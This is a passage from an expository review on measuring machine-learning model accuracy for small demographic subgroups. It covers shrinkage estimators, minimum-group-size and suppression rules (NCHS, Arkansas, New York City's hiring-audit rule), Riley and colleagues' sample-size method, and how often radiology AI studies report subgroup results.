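Even when every clinical record includes an outcome, the outcomes can give a misleading measure of a model's accuracy. If doctors treat the patients whom a model marks as high risk, some will recover, and the model's correct warnings will look like false positives. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness for Small Subgroups*, therefore measure a model's errors against the outcome each patient would have had without treatment.

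Nobody observes that outcome for treated patients, so this measure needs even more data than an ordinary error rate. The method defines measures that share information across groups and adds records from elsewhere. The added records need only patients' characteristics and group membership, not outcomes or predictions, so suitable ones are much easier to find. The method was applied to a COVID-19 risk model at a health system in the American Midwest. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the hospital recorded why patients received treatment. If doctors acted on something missing from the data, adding records will not help.

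### Whether borrowing hides the gap

The same objection applies to all these methods. An audit is meant to find groups for which the model works unusually badly, but estimates based on the assumption that a group resembles the others will tend to make it look similar to them.

If the model's true accuracy for the group of 20 people in the earlier example were 65%, and the estimate from other groups were 85%, empirical Bayes with the same A would give about 81% on average, making a 20-point gap look like a four-point one. Empirical Bayes has the smaller average error, but it is worse at detecting this group's gap. A simple interval around its estimate would exclude 85% in fewer than 1% of samples, while the interval from the group's own rows, though much wider, would exclude 85% in about 40% of samples.

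Cross-Prior Smoothing with λ = 10 would give about 72% on average, understating the gap by a third. Its typical error would still be smaller than the unsmoothed score's, at 9.7 points compared with 10.7. A method can have the lowest error in every hidden-data test and still understate the difference the auditor is looking for, because squared error penalizes understating a disadvantage as much as exaggerating it by the same amount.

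Fogliato and colleagues accept part of this. They write that someone who cares about only some of the groups should not try to minimise the average error over all of them. They also warn that their confidence intervals are designed to have 95% coverage only on average across groups, whereas ordinary intervals are designed to have it for each group. In the language-model tests, their intervals were about 20% narrower than ordinary ones, and on most datasets they contained the true value at least 90% of the time. But coverage can average 95% even if the intervals for one unusual group almost never contain the true value, and that may be the group that prompted the audit.

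Empirical Bayes borrows less when A is large, which happens when many groups differ from their predictions. Defenders of the method often cite this, but it does little to protect one badly served group among 200, because A is an average over all the groups. A 20-point gap in that group adds only 0.04 / 200 = 0.0002 to A. The defence is much stronger for a group with hundreds of test rows, because its own result dominates the estimate whatever A is.

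Another reply is to borrow information more selectively. If a regression includes race, a disadvantage that all Black people share remains visible in the estimate for Black women over 60, because the method pulls their result towards that of other Black people and other women instead of towards the overall average. Herlihy and colleagues also propose testing whether such a model fits the data. Selective borrowing is the most convincing answer to the objection because it replaces a blanket assumption of similarity with one that an auditor can state and partly check. It fails when the harm is specific to a rare combination of characteristics. The penalty then removes the coefficient that would have revealed the harm, and the group has too few people for the test of fit to detect the problem.

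Both raw scores and shrunken estimates can distort the differences between groups. Suppose the true accuracies of many groups of 20 have a standard deviation of five points around their predictions. With the variances in the worked example, the observed accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the shrunken estimates about two. The largest gap between groups is therefore usually exaggerated by raw scores and understated by shrunken estimates. The corrected variance is the right measure of how much the groups differ overall, while shrinkage is meant for estimating each group's accuracy.

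## Minimum group sizes, sample-size planning and reporting rules

Researchers often use a minimum group size to decide whether a small group's accuracy figure is good enough to publish. Some public bodies have written rules for their own figures, and New York City has one for audits of hiring software.

### Cut-offs in research papers

Fogliato and colleagues kept only groups with at least 20 rows in their tabular experiments and gave no reason for that minimum. van Breugel and colleagues set a minimum of 100 for combinations of attributes, to ensure reliable estimates. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points with 20 people and ±6 with 100. Whether either margin is acceptable depends on how large an error would matter, which neither team stated. In the full COMPAS file, a minimum of 20 would keep the 32 Asian defendants and drop the 18 Native Americans. A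 minimum of 100 would drop both groups.

van Breugel and colleagues also tried synthetic test rows on groups with fewer than ten real ones. The estimates were good, but the uncertainty intervals spanned 10 to 20 points. They considered this too wide to rely on and advised collecting more data.

Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, compared nine models from a public challenge on chest X-rays of 814 COVID-19 patients. They dropped the American Indian and Alaska Native group (two patients) and the Pacific Islander group (three) because of their size, but kept the 33 patients aged 85 or over and the 31 Asian patients.

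Groups of two or three patients are too small to be informative, but the groups kept in the analysis were also too small for some of the measures. One measure compared a group's true positive rate with that of the largest group. About a third of all patients had moderate or severe disease, the positive label, so there were probably about ten positive cases among the Asian patients. For one model, the true positive rate was 11 percentage points higher for Asian patients than for White patients, with a bootstrap interval from 7 to 15 points.

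Ten people can hardly give such a narrow interval unless the model found all ten. In that case, resampling them in the bootstrap adds no uncertainty, and the interval reflects only the sampling error of the White patients. The Wilson interval for ten out of ten runs from 72% to 100%, so the true rate for Asian patients could well be lower than the rate of about 89% for White patients. Drukker and colleagues acknowledge limited statistical power for small groups. A better minimum group size would count only the people in the denominator of each rate, here the positive cases.

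### The US standard for percentages

The National Center for Health Statistics, a US federal agency, publishes many reports without room for confidence intervals, so it needs an automatic rule for unreliable figures. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the steps:

- Suppress any percentage based on fewer than 30 people.
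- Otherwise calculate the exact 95% interval, and suppress the percentage if the interval is 30 or more points wide.
- Publish the percentage if the interval is no more than 5 points wide.
- Between those widths, suppress it if the interval is wider than 130% of the percentage itself.

For complex surveys, the minimum of 30 also applies to the effective sample size, which adjusts for related rows such as members of one household. A result of 0% or 100% that passes the other tests goes to a reviewer, because it may be important. In its report *Health, United States*, the National Center for Health Statistics replaces each unreliable percentage with an asterisk. The agency's *Reliability of Estimates* describes the standards as one set of guidelines that outside analysts may consider.

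Nobody designed these steps for model accuracy, but an evaluator could apply them to it.

| Correct predictions | Exact 95% interval | Width in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 (90%) | Not needed | Not needed | Suppress |
| 27 of 30 (90%) | 73–98% | 24 | Publish |
| 18 of 30 (60%) | 41–77% | 37 | Suppress |
| 30 of 50 (60%) | 45–74% | 28 | Publish |
| 30 of 30 (100%) | 88–100% | 12 | Send to a reviewer |

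If an evaluator withholds accuracy figures whose intervals are wider than 30 points, then for a group of 30 people they would publish an accuracy of 90% but withhold one of 60%. The interval for 60% lies entirely below 90%, so the withheld result is good evidence that the model works badly for the group. Intervals are widest for accuracies near 50%, so a limit on width removes poor results before good ones. The problem disappears at about 50 people, when even an accuracy of 50% has an interval within the limit.

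The same result can also be included in a table of accuracies but omitted from a table of error rates. If 27 of 30 predictions are correct, both intervals are 24 points wide, which is more than 130% of the 10% error rate but well under 130% of the 90% accuracy. Parker and colleagues handle such pairs by showing the reliable percentage with a footnote that its complement may be unreliable.

The standards also allow exceptions. Analysts who assess each estimate in a report individually may publish a percentage that fails the test if they justify it and mark it as failing the standards. An audit of one model is more like such a report than like a large statistical yearbook, so automatic suppression is less necessary.

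### Small counts that could identify someone

Some agencies suppress small numbers to protect privacy, whether or not the numbers are reliable. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) requires staff who prepare confidential data for the public to suppress non-zero counts below ten, with some exceptions, and any rates derived from them. Parker and colleagues treat privacy as a separate requirement that a figure must meet before anyone applies their reliability tests.

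A privacy rule can prevent a precise result from being published. Suppose a hospital applied the Arkansas limit to an audit in which a model missed five of a group's 1,000 positive cases. The miss rate of 0.5% has a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, but the hospital would withhold it because it comes from a count of five. If the model had missed no cases, the hospital could publish the result, since the limit covers only non-zero counts.

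The privacy argument is strong for hospital records. If an audit lists one Native American patient over 80 and shows that she died, an acquaintance who knows she was treated at that hospital may learn of her death. The argument is much weaker for Adult and COMPAS, because anyone can already download their rows.

### New York City's 2% rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit of hiring software as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must test the tool's effect on the sex and race categories that employers report to the federal government. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate of any category to get the impact ratio. For a tool that scores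 candidates, the share of people above the median score replaces the selection rate. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for their combinations.

None of these calculations requires knowing who would have done the job well, so an employer can comply without measuring the tool's accuracy for any group.

Section 5-301(d) of the rule lets the auditor leave out of the impact ratio calculations any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's justification, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. The department added this option after public comments but did not explain in its notice why it chose 2%.

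A category's share of the data is a poor guide to how precisely its selection rate can be estimated. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. With 168 people, as in one of the rule's examples, the auditor would have to include a category of four because it makes up 2.4% of the total.

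In that example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median. Their rate of 75% ties with Hispanic men's for the highest, so White men, whose rate is 35%, have an impact ratio of 0.47. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and White men's ratio would have fallen to 0.35 with no change in their own results.

In the rule's other example, which has 2,571 applicants, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their impact ratio of 0.79 is the only one among the 14 combinations below 0.80, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination in US hiring. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could have left this category out because it makes up only 0.7% of the applicants.

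The rule also lets an employer use test data instead if its own records are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit. It does not define that term or set a minimum number of people.

### Whether to publish an uncertain figure

The best reason to withhold an unreliable percentage is that people will repeat it without its interval. If a model is right for three of five Native American defendants, a headline calling it "60% accurate for Native Americans" would be unfounded, even if the original table described the uncertainty carefully. The problem is worse for Parker and colleagues, because many of their agency's reports cannot show intervals at all.

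Simson and colleagues object that leaving out small groups, which researchers often do for convenience and sometimes for privacy, worsens existing underrepresentation in the data. van Breugel and colleagues add that evaluation is least accurate for the groups most vulnerable to unfair treatment, and that models also tend to be least reliable for small groups. A minimum group size therefore tends to exclude the people the audit was meant to protect.

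Publishing the counts, rather than withholding them, also lets others combine results. If ten hospitals each test the same model on 15 patients from a group, no single hospital can estimate the model's accuracy for that group precisely. Together they have 150 patients, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about five percentage points if the patients are similar across hospitals.

The case for publishing is stronger in a research paper or an audit with room for intervals. The evaluator can write "three of five" instead of 60%, which shows how small the group is and discourages readers from quoting the result as a general finding. Suppression makes more sense when a table has no room to show the uncertainty or when a count could reveal a person's outcome. Even then, the evaluator can normally say that the group exists and why its result is missing. Evaluators should choose the minimum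 group size before they see the results, because otherwise they can use it to hide an embarrassing result.

### Planning for precise risks in every group

Researchers who have not yet collected their data can avoid some of these choices by planning for the small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sample-size method for clinical models that estimate a patient's risk. The method applies to the data used to build a model, so it addresses learning error and not the precision of a later test.

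Their earlier method gives a minimum number of patients for estimating the overall risk precisely and limiting overfitting. For a model that predicts acute kidney injury from nine measurements, the minimum is 511 patients. Meeting it does not guarantee precise predictions for individuals, so the new method adds five steps:

1. Choose the main predictors, including attributes such as ethnicity if they matter for fairness.
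2. Specify how these predictors are distributed together among patients, using existing or simulated data.
3. Assume a logistic regression that links the predictors to the risk.
4. Calculate how much information an average patient provides about the regression's coefficients.
5. Use this to work out how wide the interval around each patient's predicted risk will be for a given sample size.

The last two steps rest on one formula. Logistic regression works with the log-odds of the outcome, ln(risk / (1 − risk)). For a patient with predictor values x,

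variance of the predicted log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Here n is the number of patients and I is the unit information matrix, the average information per patient. The interval is the predicted log-odds plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, converted back into a risk. Since n appears only as a divisor, researchers can calculate I once and try many sample sizes. They can also solve the formula for the n that makes a patient's interval as narrow as they want.

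In a very simple model, the role of group size is easy to see. If ethnicity is the only predictor, the variance for a member of a group reduces to

1 / (number of patients in the group × risk × (1 − risk))

With 13 patients in the group and a risk of 17%, the interval runs from about 5% to 47%. With 508 patients, it runs from 14% to 21%. If the model leaves out ethnicity and predicts the same risk for everyone, it estimates that risk from all 511 patients, and the interval for every group is 14% to 21%.

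#### The kidney injury example

Riley and colleagues applied their method to 20,413 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. The table shows how many patients each ethnic group would have in a random sample of 511. The last two columns are for a model that includes ethnicity, which raises the minimum sample size from 511 to 795. The final column gives the average probability that this model would put a patient on the opposite side of a 10% risk threshold from their assumed true risk.

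| Recorded ethnicity | Full dataset | Sample of 511 | Average interval width, in points | Wrong side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14,774 | 370 | 13 | 10% |
| Black | 1,584 | 40 | 24 | 13% |
| Hispanic | 731 | 18 | 29 | 16% |
| Asian | 508 | 13 | 35 | 19% |
| Other | 579 | 14 | 32 | 19% |
| Unknown | 2,237 | 56 | 21 | 12% |

A sample of 795 would include about 20 Asian patients, and if the model includes ethnicity, their predicted risks would be almost three times as uncertain as those of White patients. The average uncertainty interval across all patients is 17 points wide, which hides this difference because most patients are White. If the model leaves out ethnicity, a sample of 511 gives an average width of 17 points for both White and Asian patients.

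That equality does not make it safe to leave ethnicity out. The method treats the assumed regression as true, so it measures only the uncertainty from a limited sample. If Asian patients had a higher risk than White patients with the same measurements, a model without ethnicity would give them precise predictions that were too low. Including ethnicity could correct this, but the correction would be based on few patients. Riley and colleagues expect much less of a problem with all 20,413 patients.

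#### How narrow is narrow enough

The required number also depends on the decision the model supports. In a second example, Riley and colleagues considered a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no risk factors. The usual minimum is 453 patients, but keeping every patient's interval within ten points would require 9,126.

The patients who determine that number have a risk of 49%. According to the paper's regression, they are the 2.1% with all three risk factors, although the text describes them as a rarer group. With a sample of 453 patients, the interval for their risk runs from 28% to 70%. If doctors offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, this uncertainty doesn't affect who in the group is offered it, because everyone would qualify. Riley and colleagues therefore think 453 may be enough for that decision. At a threshold of 20%, they suggest about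 1,224, because other patients have risks closer to the cut-off.

The method is limited for tabular benchmarks because it covers only logistic regression, and more flexible models often need more data. In the kidney example, Riley and colleagues had to assume that all nine measurements were equally important, because earlier papers had not reported enough detail. They recommend trying several assumptions and checking the model's stability once the real data are available.

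### How often subgroup results appear

The evidence on reporting practice for commercial products comes from medical imaging. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) checked whether 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products reported results by sex, age, or race and ethnicity.

| | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tested a commercial product | 545 |
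| Gave patient numbers for at least one set of groups | 392 |
| Gave performance for at least one set of groups | 83 |
| Gave both | 77 |

Only 14% of the studies therefore gave both, and the share with usable results may be lower. Of the 67 studies that gave performance by age, 27 did not state how many patients were in each age group. Some of these 27 may count among the 77 only because they gave patient numbers for another attribute, such as sex. Eight studies gave both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity.

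Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement over time. The odds that a study gave subgroup results rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. They also found no link between subgroup reporting and sponsorship by the manufacturer, but that interval ran from about half the odds to almost double, so a substantial effect remains possible. A single author searched for and selected the studies, which may have introduced errors.

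Many of the studies would also have been too small for useful subgroup results. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test products that detect tuberculosis. They calculated that measuring a true positive rate of 90% to within five points takes 139 infected patients of each sex, or about 1,400 men and 1,400 women if 10% of patients are infected. By similar calculations, 14 of the 21 datasets were probably too small to compare the sexes. One had 3,047 patients, but only about 0.2% had tuberculosis.

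Walston and colleagues suggest that when a study's patients lack demographic records, the product should also be tested on a benchmark dataset with enough people in each group. This test could reveal a weakness, but the result may not apply to the study's patients.

### What guidance and law require

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers justify their sample size and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. It does not set a minimum size for those subgroups. Riley and colleagues note that many studies still do not justify their sample size, although the guideline and its predecessor both recommend doing so.

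The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but does not specify how many people from each group are enough. A developer could meet a demand for proportional representation with 20 Asian patients in a sample of 795 and still be unable to measure the model's accuracy for them reliably.

Walston and colleagues stress that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration or a European CE mark shows that a medical product performs its intended function, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers also do not have to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

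Walston and colleagues describe a cycle in which regulators lack the data they need to write rules, and companies and researchers provide little data because there are no rules. Regulators could begin to break this cycle without agreeing on a minimum group size. They could require evaluators to report the number of people and the number of positive cases in every recorded group, and to state a reason for withholding any result, much as New York does with impact ratios.
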